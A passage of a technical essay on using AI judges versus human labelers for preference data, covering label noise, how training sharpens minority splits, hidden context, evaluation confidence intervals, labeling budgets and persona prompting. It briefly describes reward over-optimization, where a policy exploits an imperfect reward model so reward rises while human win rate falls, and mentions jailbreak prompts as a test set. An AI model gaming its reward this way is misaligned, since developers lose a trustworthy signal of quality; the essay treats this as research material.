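| The AI item component is larger than the human one, and the AI average departs from the human average in a regular way, for example with length | The AI judges share a bias that the generalizability coefficient counts as signal |

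None of the studies in this section compares repeat labels from people with repeated AI calls on the same items, so none can fill in the whole table. The essay study can't separate noise from persistent disagreement for either kind of judge. Nakamura and colleagues ran some models repeatedly, but their comparison uses one label per person for each text under each set of rules. The story study shows lasting differences in readers' general taste, but not in their views of particular pairs.

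There is even less evidence for the tasks where value disagreement matters most. No direct test of this kind exists for comparisons of everyday chatbot answers, decisions about when a model should refuse, political advice, or moral questions like the one about the father.

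## What the lost variance costs in training and evaluation

Random error in preference labels mainly means that a developer needs more data. Suppose people pick A over B 60% of the time, and careless clicking then reverses a quarter of their labels. The split shrinks to 55–45, half as far from even, so the developer needs about four times as many labels to establish that A is ahead. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend kept the same shape as with clean labels. The paper's theory predicts that the shape will hold, but only with more comparisons.

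An AI judge that makes fewer random errors makes each label more informative. Whether the trained model also improves depends on what else the judge removes from the labels or adds to them.

### AlpacaFarm

The most direct test of this used models that are now long outdated. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, and collected labels on pairs of its responses to 10,000 instructions. The labels came from crowdworkers, from GPT-4 with a single prompt, and from a pool of 13 simulated judges built from several models and prompts. To make the pool resemble people, they also flipped 25% of its labels at random. They then trained the model on each set of labels with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

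| Source of labels | Label variance | Over-optimization | Human win rate of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| Simulated pool with flipped labels | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

The win rates are against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Before this training, the model's win rate was 44%. "Label variance" here means how often one label differs from the majority of three others from the same source. The human figure of 0.35 would result if labelers split about 73–27 on every pair. It combines persistent disagreement with occasion noise. It probably understates both, because the researchers kept only the 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with them on more than 70% of test questions.

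The bottom two rows show the gain from removing noise. Before the flips, the pool and GPT-4 each agreed with the human majority 65% of the time. Training on GPT-4's labels raised the win rate by six points, but training on the noisy pool's labels did not raise it. The flips probably explain most of that difference, although the pool also mixed 13 judges with different leanings.

But human labels were much noisier than GPT-4's and still produced the best model. Its five-point lead over the GPT-4-trained model is only about two standard errors, and the evaluators came from the same small group of crowdworkers who provided the training labels, which favors the model trained on those labels. Still, something besides low variance clearly mattered. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the usual view that human feedback is noisy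 with little bias and AI feedback is the opposite. But human labels are biased too. In AlpacaFarm, both the crowdworkers and the simulated judges preferred longer responses.

The column on over-optimization shows how steady labels can mislead developers. A reward model is an imperfect estimate of what the judges want, so training hard against it eventually favors responses that it scores too highly. The reward keeps rising while the win rate falls. Dubois and colleagues saw this with human labels and the noisy pool, but not with GPT-4's labels. A developer who relied on GPT-4 would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer, and would also have picked the wrong method. GPT-4 rated generating 1,024 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward as much better than PPO, but PPO won 55% to 51% with human labels and human evaluators.

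Dubois and colleagues suggest that variable labels make the reward model worse, which leads to over-optimization. Their evidence is that over-optimization was strongest with both the 13 judges and the flips, and also seemed to occur with the flips alone. But the conditions differed in another way. GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so any preference of GPT-4's that people don't share would have raised both the reward and the measured win rate. The lack of a decline in win rate therefore shows that the reward model fit GPT-4 well, but it is weak evidence about whether people would have seen a decline.

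A developer can guard against over-optimization by having people compare versions of the model from several stages of training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback also slows it, but helps less with each round.

Imitating human variance with the noisy pool was useful for choosing a training method, even though it was harmful for training the final model. When Dubois and colleagues ranked methods by their results in the simulation, the ranking correlated at 0.98 with the one from human labels and human evaluation.

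### What training does to a 60–40 split

We can't tell from AlpacaFarm's win rates who lost out when labels became more uniform. To see that, we can return to the question about the dying father, where 60% of labels favor A whether each person wavers or the population is split into two camps.

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A depends on the difference between two rewards:

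$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

To match a 60–40 split, the difference has to be ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Both populations produce the same labels, so both produce this margin.

When the developer trains the language model, or policy, on this reward, a penalty keeps it close to the starting model π₀:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathrm{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

KL is a measure of how far two distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A instead of B by

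$$e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result and note that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that started out writing A and B equally often would write A 98.3% of the time.

This does little harm if everyone wavers between the two responses, because each person gets the one they pick slightly more often. If people instead fall into two camps with opposite preferences, the larger camp goes from getting its preferred response half the time to getting it 98.3% of the time, and the smaller camp drops from half to 1.7%. An evaluation that averages over people still favors this policy over one that reproduces the split, just as agreement scores favor a judge that always sides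 with the majority.

All of that happens with human labels. To find the additional loss from an AI judge, suppose the judge picks A on 95% of calls. (If it always picked A, no finite margin would fit its labels exactly.) The margin rises from 0.405 to 2.94, and the table shows how often each policy would write B.

| Penalty β | Trained on human labels, 60–40 | Trained on AI labels, 95–5 |
|---|---|---|
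| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | Practically never |

Xu and colleagues propose measuring "minority regret", which is how much worse off a minority is than with a model trained only for that group. Such a model would almost always write B. At a β of 0.1, the minority's regret is already about 98 percentage points with human labels, and AI labels raise it only to 100. At a β of 1, regret rises from about 60 points with human labels to 95 with AI labels. The AI judge therefore does the most harm when developers are trying to preserve the split, because other training would mostly remove it even with human labels.

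Many developers remove part of this variance even earlier, by taking a majority vote before training. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the majority of five labels will favor A 68% of the time. At a β of 0.1, a policy trained on those votes would write B about once in 2,000 responses. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives a real example of what such votes remove. It models the rules that people seem to follow when labeling safety, and finds that most demographic groups have rules that flag as unsafe some material the majority had labeled safe.

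These losses also affect far more people than are in the minority on any one question. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that one user can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If people split 60–40 on each of three questions and the splits are independent, only 22% of people are in the majority on all three. A model that always follows the majority would disappoint the other 78% on at least one question.

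The calculation so far assumes that the starting model writes A and B equally often. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces the loss of minority opinions to the starting model. If that model writes B only 1% of the time and β is 1, training on the 60–40 labels leaves B at 0.7%, even though 40% of people prefer it. B is so rare in this example because of the starting model, not because of the labels or the judge.

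An AI judge that favors the minority's preference does more harm than one that overstates the majority's. If it picked B on 95% of calls, the policy would write B almost every time, and a random person would get the response they prefer about 40% of the time instead of 60%. This harm comes from a wrong average verdict, and lower variance makes the judge repeat the mistake more consistently.

### When random variation is worth keeping

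The Bradley–Terry model estimates how strong a preference is from how often it reverses. If people choose the better response 60% of the time on one pair and 95% of the time on another, the estimated preference is about seven times as strong for the second pair. A perfectly consistent judge picks the better response every time in both cases, so from its choices alone the close call looks as clear as the other. A reward model can recover some of the lost information by comparing many similar items, and a developer can ask the AI judge for ratings or use its probabilities.

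Variety can also come from indifference. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that people like about equally. If the labels happen to favour one of them 52–48, a policy with a β of 0.01 would use that word 99.97% of the time. The model's writing becomes more repetitive, even though no one's values have been overridden.

They propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the policy close to the starting model and one that keeps its outputs varied. When the weight on variety is 1, the policy follows the split in the labels, apart from the influence of the starting model. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method increased variety with less loss of quality than raising the temperature did. It worked best at an intermediate weight, which they suggest may be due to noise in the labels. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in their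 dataset. Much of that disagreement may have been random error, which a policy that follows the split would also reproduce.

So the same sharpening can correct mistakes or remove one side of a real disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues proved that a developer can't determine which is happening from single labels, so the right weight on variety depends on repeat labels. If the labels come from an AI judge, the method can only reproduce that judge's split. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes another approach that depends on its labels in the same way. It fits several reward models whose combined choices match the observed preferences.

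### Hidden context and the Borda count

Training on human labels combines the preferences of people who want different things into one reward function, without recording whose they are. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but doesn't reach the reward model, including the judge's identity, mood and reading of the instructions.

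Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score information about the grant as unhelpful. The low-income minority then loses information it needs to pay for college, while the benefit to most users is only a little convenience.

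The same can happen with the question about the father. Suppose the 60% who prefer A would be one point happier with it on some scale, while the other 40% would be three points happier with B. B is better on average, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, but the reward model ranks A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone, even with unlimited data. They also prove that the reward model does rank responses by their average benefit when hidden context acts as random noise that is independent and identically distributed for every response. Treating disagreement as noise is therefore safe only when it is noise of this kind.

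Counting strength this way assumes that one person's points can be compared with another's, which many people dispute. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when there are more than two responses and every pair is equally likely to be compared, the reward model ranks them by Borda count. This score, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that a response beats each of the others, so the model doesn't simply follow the majority here either. Suppose the father example also has a response C that lists reasons on both sides and makes no suggestion. The larger camp ranks the responses A, B, C, and the smaller one ranks them B, C, A.

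| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now ranks first, although 60% of people still prefer A to B. B leads by about 0.3 in the fitted rewards, and with a β of 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to write each response would end up writing B about 95% of the time.

An AI judge that agrees with the majority on every one of these pairs would rank the answers A, B, C, and a policy trained on its labels would write A. The human labels lead to B instead, because the minority's votes show that both camps find B acceptable. Even if A should win because most people prefer it, a developer who checks only agreement with majority labels won't notice that the two sets of labels lead to different answers.

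But people can gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the larger camp pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also put disagreement to practical use, with a method that estimates a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which criterion each rater had used. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. One version of their method reduced this to 13.4% by scoring each response by the low end of its range. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

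The conflict in those labels came from different instructions, not different values, and the method can't distinguish between the two. The example still shows that inconsistent labels can provide a useful warning. Labels from an AI judge that applied one fixed trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness would not have provided it.

### Reward models where people disagree

Real reward models also seem to do worse where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a motto or a metaphor, and 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared the human averages with scores from six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. The scores tracked the averages less well when people disagreed a lot or thought the responses were similar in quality.

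Some of that drop in correlation would occur even if the judge were as good as before, because responses of similar quality leave little variation to track and an average of 25 conflicting ratings is itself less precise. In the ratings data, the smallest group of high-disagreement responses contained only 15. The study also compared judges with the human average, so it doesn't test whether any AI judge reproduces the division among people.

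Errors on close pairs still matter a great deal in training. Suppose people like two responses equally, but the reward model happens to score one 0.2 higher. With a β of 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to write either response would end up writing the higher-scored one 88% of the time. Jiang and colleagues worry that training will favor one of several answers that people find equally good in this way.

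The title of their paper refers to another finding, that language models give similar answers to open-ended prompts. When they sampled 50 responses from one model to the same prompt, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where unrelated responses score 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to one prompt are bound to resemble each other. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but there is no human baseline to show how much variety to expect. The criticism doesn't concern the human ratings.

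Neither paper shows that AI labels make models more alike. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Murthy and colleagues in which training on either human or AI feedback reduced the variety of concepts in models' answers. A developer whose model becomes repetitive after training on AI labels therefore needs to compare it with a model trained on human labels.

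### Training on both kinds of label

An ideal experiment would train one copy of a model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same items, then ask people on each side of a value disagreement how satisfied they are with each model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes suitable training data. An AI judge relabeled 155,577 pairs that people had already judged, and matched 68% of the human labels. Each pair had only one human label, so the other 32% could be the AI judge's errors, people's errors or minority views.

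*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the ideal. Ding and colleagues used simulated people, each with a written profile and a set of preferences. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, predicted each person's preferences from the profile. They trained one version of the model entirely on these predictions and another entirely on the actual preferences in the dataset. They measured how well each version predicted new preferences, on average and for the tenth of people it predicted worst.

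Training on the actual preferences gave better predictions than training on the AI labels, though the published comparisons suggest that the average difference was small, perhaps one to three percentage points. Ding and colleagues then replaced 20% of the AI labels with actual ones, mostly for comparisons where they expected the AI labels to be wrong. This recovered 75% to 86% of the average difference, and 72% to 105% of the difference for the worst-served tenth. Recovery can exceed 100% because the model trained on all the actual labels isn't necessarily the best possible one.

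That doesn't mean an ordinary AI judge does little harm. An ordinary judge gives one verdict for everybody, whereas the model here saw each person's profile and tried to predict what that person would choose. The "people" were also synthetic, so their preferences may be easier to predict from a profile than those of real people. Ding and colleagues asked 13 real raters to rank some of the trained models' responses, but the raters judged how well each response suited a simulated person, and the ranking left out the model trained only on AI labels.

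So there is good theoretical reason to expect a loss for minorities, and some evidence that more accurate labels for individuals reduce it. These experiments did not measure how large the loss is for real people, beyond what averaging human labels already causes.

### Win rates without the margin

In evaluation, an AI judge that always sides with the majority can change which model wins. Suppose people prefer model N's response 60–40 on 55% of items and model M's response 95–5 on the other 45%. N's win rate among people is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.05 ≈ 35%. The AI judge gives N a win rate of 55%, because it counts a 60–40 preference the same as a 95–5 one.

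The human win rate is 35% whether the 60–40 items come from individuals who waver or from camps that consistently disagree. Taking a majority vote among people on each item would produce the same error as using the AI judge. Developers can avoid this error by asking AI judges for ratings or graded preferences and checking, on a sample of items, whether the strength of those preferences matches the human split.

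### Intervals that are too narrow

AI labels are so cheap that a developer can collect a very large number, and the resulting average looks extremely precise. The precision is partly an illusion, because labels of the same item, or from the same judge, are not independent. With $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ calls per judge and item, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_i}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_j}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

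Repeated calls to the same judges reduce only occasion noise. In the earlier example, ten AI models each rated 200 responses twice. The variance components were 0.70 for items, 0.05 for judges, 0.08 for their interaction and 0.07 for occasion noise. The uncertainty in the average rating depends on which of these components the developer counts as error.

| Assumption | Standard error | 95% interval |
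|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 labels are independent | 0.015 | ±0.03 |
| The responses are a sample, the ten judges are fixed | 0.060 | ±0.12 |
| Both the responses and the judges are samples | 0.093 | ±0.18 |

The naive interval is four to six times too narrow. Making 100 calls instead of two would shrink its standard error to 0.002 and leave the other two standard errors almost unchanged. Labels from people who all rate the same items have the same problem, but few developers can afford enough of them to make it this severe. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites work showing that standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones when they account for repeated sampling of the same items.

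Hossain and colleagues had ten AI judges compare responses that a benchmark marks as better with responses it marks as worse. Because the judges' errors were correlated, the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, and treating all votes as independent understated the variance of the average by a factor of about 2.85. In samples of 100 pairs from one part of the benchmark, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation. In one sample, the same 1,000 votes gave a z-score of 2.03 by the first test, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, and 1.52 by the second.

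The size of the problem depends on the items. On questions about factual accuracy, the naive test alone found a significant difference in 22% of samples, compared with at most 2% on mathematics and precise instructions. According to the benchmark, the responses in these comparisons did differ in quality, so the naive test's extra findings weren't false. But the test showed more certainty than the votes supported, and the same error would produce false winners if two models were equally good.

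Ignoring differences between judges causes a related problem in rankings. In simulations in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), a standard ranking method treated all judges as equally reliable, and its uncertainty intervals missed the true scores too often. More comparisons made this worse because the intervals kept shrinking around a biased estimate.

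Bias that all the AI judges share requires human labels to correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the standard correction for verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect". If the judge recognizes a share $q_1$ of correct responses and a share $q_0$ of incorrect ones, and it calls a share $\hat p$ of all responses correct, the estimated true share is

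$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With a $q_1$ of 0.9 and a $q_0$ of 0.7, the judge calls 60% of responses correct when only 50% are. After 100,000 verdicts, the naive interval is about 60% ± 0.3 points, which excludes the true value. The correction brings the estimate back to 50%, but the developer has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from responses that people have also judged. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect human-judged responses, the interval is about ±9 points, and more AI verdicts would barely narrow it.

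The correction can produce wide intervals when the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulated judges that were right 60% of the time and found that the correction's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from newer methods. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use the correction because, unlike the alternatives they examined, it stays unbiased when the human-labeled responses come from a different mix than the ones under test.

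The correction also assumes that every item has one right answer and that any human disagreement has been resolved. That is reasonable for grading mathematics. On the question about the father, however, the correction would adjust the AI judge's verdicts towards whichever answer the developer had declared correct, and the reported interval would not reflect the 40% who disagreed.

An overall score based on AI labels can be about right while the estimate for one group of people is well off. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) used AI labels to estimate how different groups would rate the same texts. The intervals from AI labels alone often missed a group's true average, even when the prompt told the model to answer as a member of that group. In one dataset the AI labels were least accurate for Black raters, while in two others the error didn't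 differ between groups. Detecting an error in one group's estimate requires labels from that group.

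## Choosing which labels should still come from people

People disagree persistently about some types of item in a dataset and hardly at all about others, so developers can keep human judges for the first group and use AI judges for the rest.

The developer first runs a pilot with the protocol described earlier, in which people and AI judges label the same random sample of items. The developer sorts the items into types, such as coding or family advice, before seeing any labels. The pilot can be fairly small. In a test on AI labels, Messing found that a small sample led to the same broad recommendations about where to spend money as one eight times as large.

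For each type, the developer estimates persistent disagreement among people and checks whether the AI judges' average verdicts match the human averages. A pooled agreement score can't replace this check, because it often makes AI judges appear to match or beat people when the people disagree, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found. An invented pilot might give these results, for choices coded +1 and −1:

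| Type of item | Persistent disagreement | Do AI averages match human ones? | Who should label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether code works | 0.04 | Yes | AI judges, with a small human audit |
| Refusals under a written policy | 0.05 | No, AI judges are stricter | People, until a better prompt closes the gap |
| Length and layout | 0.20 | Yes | AI judges, if the developer is content to average taste away |
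| Medication | 0.30 | No | Pharmacists and doctors |
| End-of-life decisions | 0.45 | No, AI judges nearly always side with the majority | People from the affected population |

The developer can't fill in the last column from the numbers alone. Someone has to read the medication items to find out that the disagreement comes from pharmacists who notice dangerous advice. For end-of-life decisions, the labels should come from people like those the answers affect, such as patients and their relatives, with quotas for communities that see family decisions differently.

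The threshold between low and high disagreement is also a choice. Saravanan and colleagues used 0.15 when they simulated their rule for denoising, personalizing or querying. Suppose a share *q* of people always picks B and everyone else always picks A. Persistent disagreement is then 4*q*(1 − *q*), so a threshold of 0.15 lets an AI judge overrule a firm minority of about 4%, and a threshold of 0.36 lets it overrule one of 10%. A developer can choose the smallest minority whose view shouldn't disappear and calculate the threshold from its size.

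These estimates are averages, so a type with little disagreement overall can still contain a few divisive items. To find them, Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several AI models and sending people the items on which the models disagree. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts spent a few hours on such cases, and the resulting labeling instructions outperformed a set that had taken months. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites cost reductions of 50% to 96% from having people relabel only the items on which a model was least confident. It also cites evidence that people defer to an AI label when they see one, so reviewers should label each item before seeing the AI's label.

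Nakamura and colleagues argue that attentive human coders should not automatically take priority over recent models. That is reasonable for tasks with written rules, but on matters of taste or morality, AI judges may all agree on an item that people disagree about. Looking for disagreement among AI judges will not find those items, so people should also label a random sample of the items on which the AI judges agree.

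### A budget example

In the earlier rating example, the human variance components were 0.50 for responses, 0.10 for judges' severity, 0.30 for the item-by-judge interaction and 0.40 for occasion noise. Suppose three people have each rated the same 200 responses once. A human label costs $1, an AI call costs 5 cents, and the developer has $600 left. The AI judges have an interaction variance of 0.08 and a noise variance of 0.07. Their shared bonus for long responses has a variance of 0.20.

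The table uses the D-study formula to compare the accuracy of four ways of spending the money. Accuracy is the squared correlation with the true value. In the AI rows, the AI ratings are combined with the three human ones, with more weight on whichever is more precise.

| Purchase | Cost | What it reduces | Accuracy for the average human view | Accuracy for one person's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
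| Nothing | $0 | – | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Three more people | $600 | Interaction and noise among people | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| A repeat by the same three people | $600 | Noise among people | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 60 calls per response to one AI judge | $600 | Noise in that judge | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One call per response to each of ten AI judges | $100 | Interaction and noise among AI judges | 0.82 | 0.50 |

If only the average matters, the ten AI judges are the best value. Most of the 60 calls to one judge are wasted, since a single call per response, for $10 in total, already raises the accuracy to 0.78. With three people, the accuracy can't rise above 0.82 however many AI judges the developer adds, because they can't remove the length bonus.

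None of the AI purchases measures how people differ. Adding three more people doesn't help much either, because the interaction can't be separated from the noise when each person labels each item only once. The developer could do better by spending $100 on the ten AI judges, $400 on two more people, and $100 on 100 repeats spread over the five people. This raises accuracy for the average view to about 0.86, and the repeats are enough to estimate persistent disagreement among these five people to within roughly 0.13 of its true value of 0.30. The plan assumes that the developer knows the size of the AI judges' shared bias, which the pilot has to measure.

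Whether to rate more items or use more people per item depends on the question. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating many documents once ranked systems more stably than rating half as many twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models by their average distance from human ratings, and with 1,000 items, it took at least 25 people per item to detect a difference. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of people per item rose from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety and from 9 to 20 for toxicity when the simulation tracked how each person behaves across items. Few developers can afford that many people for every item, which is another reason to concentrate human ratings on the items where people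 disagree.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

Developers can recover some variation simply by keeping more of an AI judge's output. A judge that rates a response from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each number, and developers usually keep only the most probable one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used the average of the whole distribution instead, which was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across four models. Much of the gain came from pairs of responses whose most probable scores tied. When GPT-4o rated responses separately, this happened on 17% of pairs in one benchmark, and the averages were 72% accurate on those pairs.

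Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in writing before it answers, narrowed the distribution of the model's verdicts in every case that Wang and colleagues report. When GPT-4o chose between two responses, the average standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, so the model was nearly certain of a response once it had written an argument for it. For ratings, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases, but small models often needed it when choosing between two responses.

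Better accuracy doesn't mean that the probabilities match the division among people. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested this more directly by asking three recent models to state a probability for every category, then comparing these with the shares of human votes. For news sentences that five people had labeled, Claude Sonnet 5's probabilities were about half as far from the human shares as its top answer was (a divergence of 0.130 against 0.259). Some of this improvement is automatic, since a single answer can't match a divided vote. But among sentences with the same top answer, a higher probability generally went with more human votes for that answer when it was "factual" or "opinion". There was no such pattern for "mixed", the category where one would most want it.

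### Asking for the human split

A developer can also ask the model directly what share of people would choose A. Ni, Fan and colleagues compared this with asking for the most likely human label ten times and counting the answers in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025). They tested both methods on hate speech, emotions and the chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2. Asking for the share identified divisive items better in 95% of 120 settings.

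Ni and colleagues also compared reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary models built on the same base. On items where people were sharply divided, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. Forcing them to think longer rarely helped, but ordinary models did better when they reasoned first. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results because the models were doing different tasks. Reasoning towards a verdict commits a model to one side, while reasoning about how people would vote can lead it to consider several. When Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and an ordinary one gave different predictions, the reasoning model usually assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. These models date from early 2025, so newer ones could behave differently.

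Predictions were weak for chatbot preferences. In the best setting, the predicted variance correlated with the actual variance at only 0.23, though the actual variance is also noisy because each pair has only a handful of labels. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human labels did better on most of the emotion data. On sharply divided HelpSteer2 pairs, one of them missed the human share by an average of only 0.094, against 0.180 for the best prompted model. But a model that always answers "50%" would miss by just 0.1 when two of five people dissent, and on a random sample of pairs the fine-tuned model's predictions of disagreement were practically uncorrelated with actual disagreement. A developer should therefore test any such predictor on a mix of divisive and uncontroversial items.

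### Personas

Many developers try to restore variety by telling an AI judge to answer as, say, a 60-year-old woman with a college degree. This can only work to the extent that such traits predict labels. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten datasets with information about the people who labeled them. Traits such as age, gender and attitudes explained at most 10.6% of the variance in labels, compared with 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012.

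That understates the role of background in two ways. First, the total variance includes occasion noise, which no trait could explain. In the rating example, lasting differences between people make up 31% of the variance, so traits that explained 10% of the total would account for about a third of those differences. Second, Hu and Collier's regression gives each trait the same effect on every text, so it misses a group that is stricter about one topic and more lenient about another. Even so, a demographic profile leaves out most of what distinguishes one person's labels from another's, and putting the profile in a prompt captures only part of what it does contain. On irony detection, where traits explained 9% of the variance, adding them to the prompt raised the explained variance by an average of one percentage point.

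A persona can also make the judge less like the group it names. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the ratings of 23 open models with those of real demographic groups. Without a persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. When told to answer as a Black person, instruction-trained models moved further from Black raters, most of all on offensiveness. Black raters did find the comments more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were practically average, yet the "woman" persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype of who takes offense. Models without instruction training moved closer to every group when given its persona, so personas might work better if developers trained models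 differently.

The amount of variety that personas produce is also unreliable. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), personas raised the diversity of models' starting views from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level of 18.8, but the models' views then changed differently from people's during deliberation. In a small test in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), AI judges with personas agreed with each other on 91.7% of comparisons, excluding ties, while people agreed on 58.0%. Developers who use personas should check them against labels from the real group, which requires recruiting the people the personas were meant to replace.

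### Models of individual judges

A more promising approach is to train models on the labels particular people gave. Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey these methods in *Beyond Consensus*. Some train one network to process the item, with a separate output for each person. Others represent each person as a list of numbers, which the network combines with its representation of the item to predict that person's label. The second kind can handle thousands of people with few labels each, and developers can use it to simulate a jury whose members they choose.

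Chen and colleagues tested how much history such a model needs. Prompts containing 50 of a person's earlier labels and explanations gave weak and unstable imitations. Fine-tuning a small model on that person's history worked better, and also training it to contrast the person's answers with other people's answers to the same items improved it further. But each dataset had only four labelers, and the models partly learned writing style.

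These methods need several labels from each person, and they can't supply the views of people outside the sample. They are probably best for extending human labels to new items of the same type, for example by predicting how 50 known people would judge 10,000 new questions about family decisions. The developer should then check the predictions by asking some of those people to judge some of the new questions.

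### Removing unreliable labels but keeping groups

Any of these methods will also reproduce carelessness if the human labels contain it. The usual cleaning methods penalize anyone who often departs from the consensus. NUTMEG, a statistical model by Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, instead assumes that each group of people has its own right answer to each item. For judge *j* from group *k*, the probability of giving label *a* to item *i* is

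$$P(a) = \theta_j\,[T_{ik}=a] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

Here $T_{ik}$ is the group's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if *a* is that answer and 0 otherwise. θ is the judge's reliability, and ξ describes what the judge tends to choose when not paying attention. The method estimates all of these together, so people count as reliable if they usually agree with their own group.

Suppose judges pay attention 90% of the time and otherwise toss a coin between A and B. A judge then gives the group's answer 95% of the time. If A and B are equally likely to be the group's answer at first, one B label from a group member makes B 19 times as likely as A, and a second makes it 361 times as likely. A majority vote among five people would discard both labels if the other three chose A. If judges pay attention only half the time, a single B label makes B just three times as likely as A.

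In simulations with a minority of 20%, NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's answers, while methods that assume one right answer lost more of them as the groups' views diverged. But NUTMEG needs enough people from each group. When the minority was 30% of the pool, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on its answers, but at 10% even 15 labels weren't enough. This is because five randomly assigned people include nobody from a 10% minority 59% of the time. Assigning two or three people from each group to every item takes far fewer labels than adding people at random.

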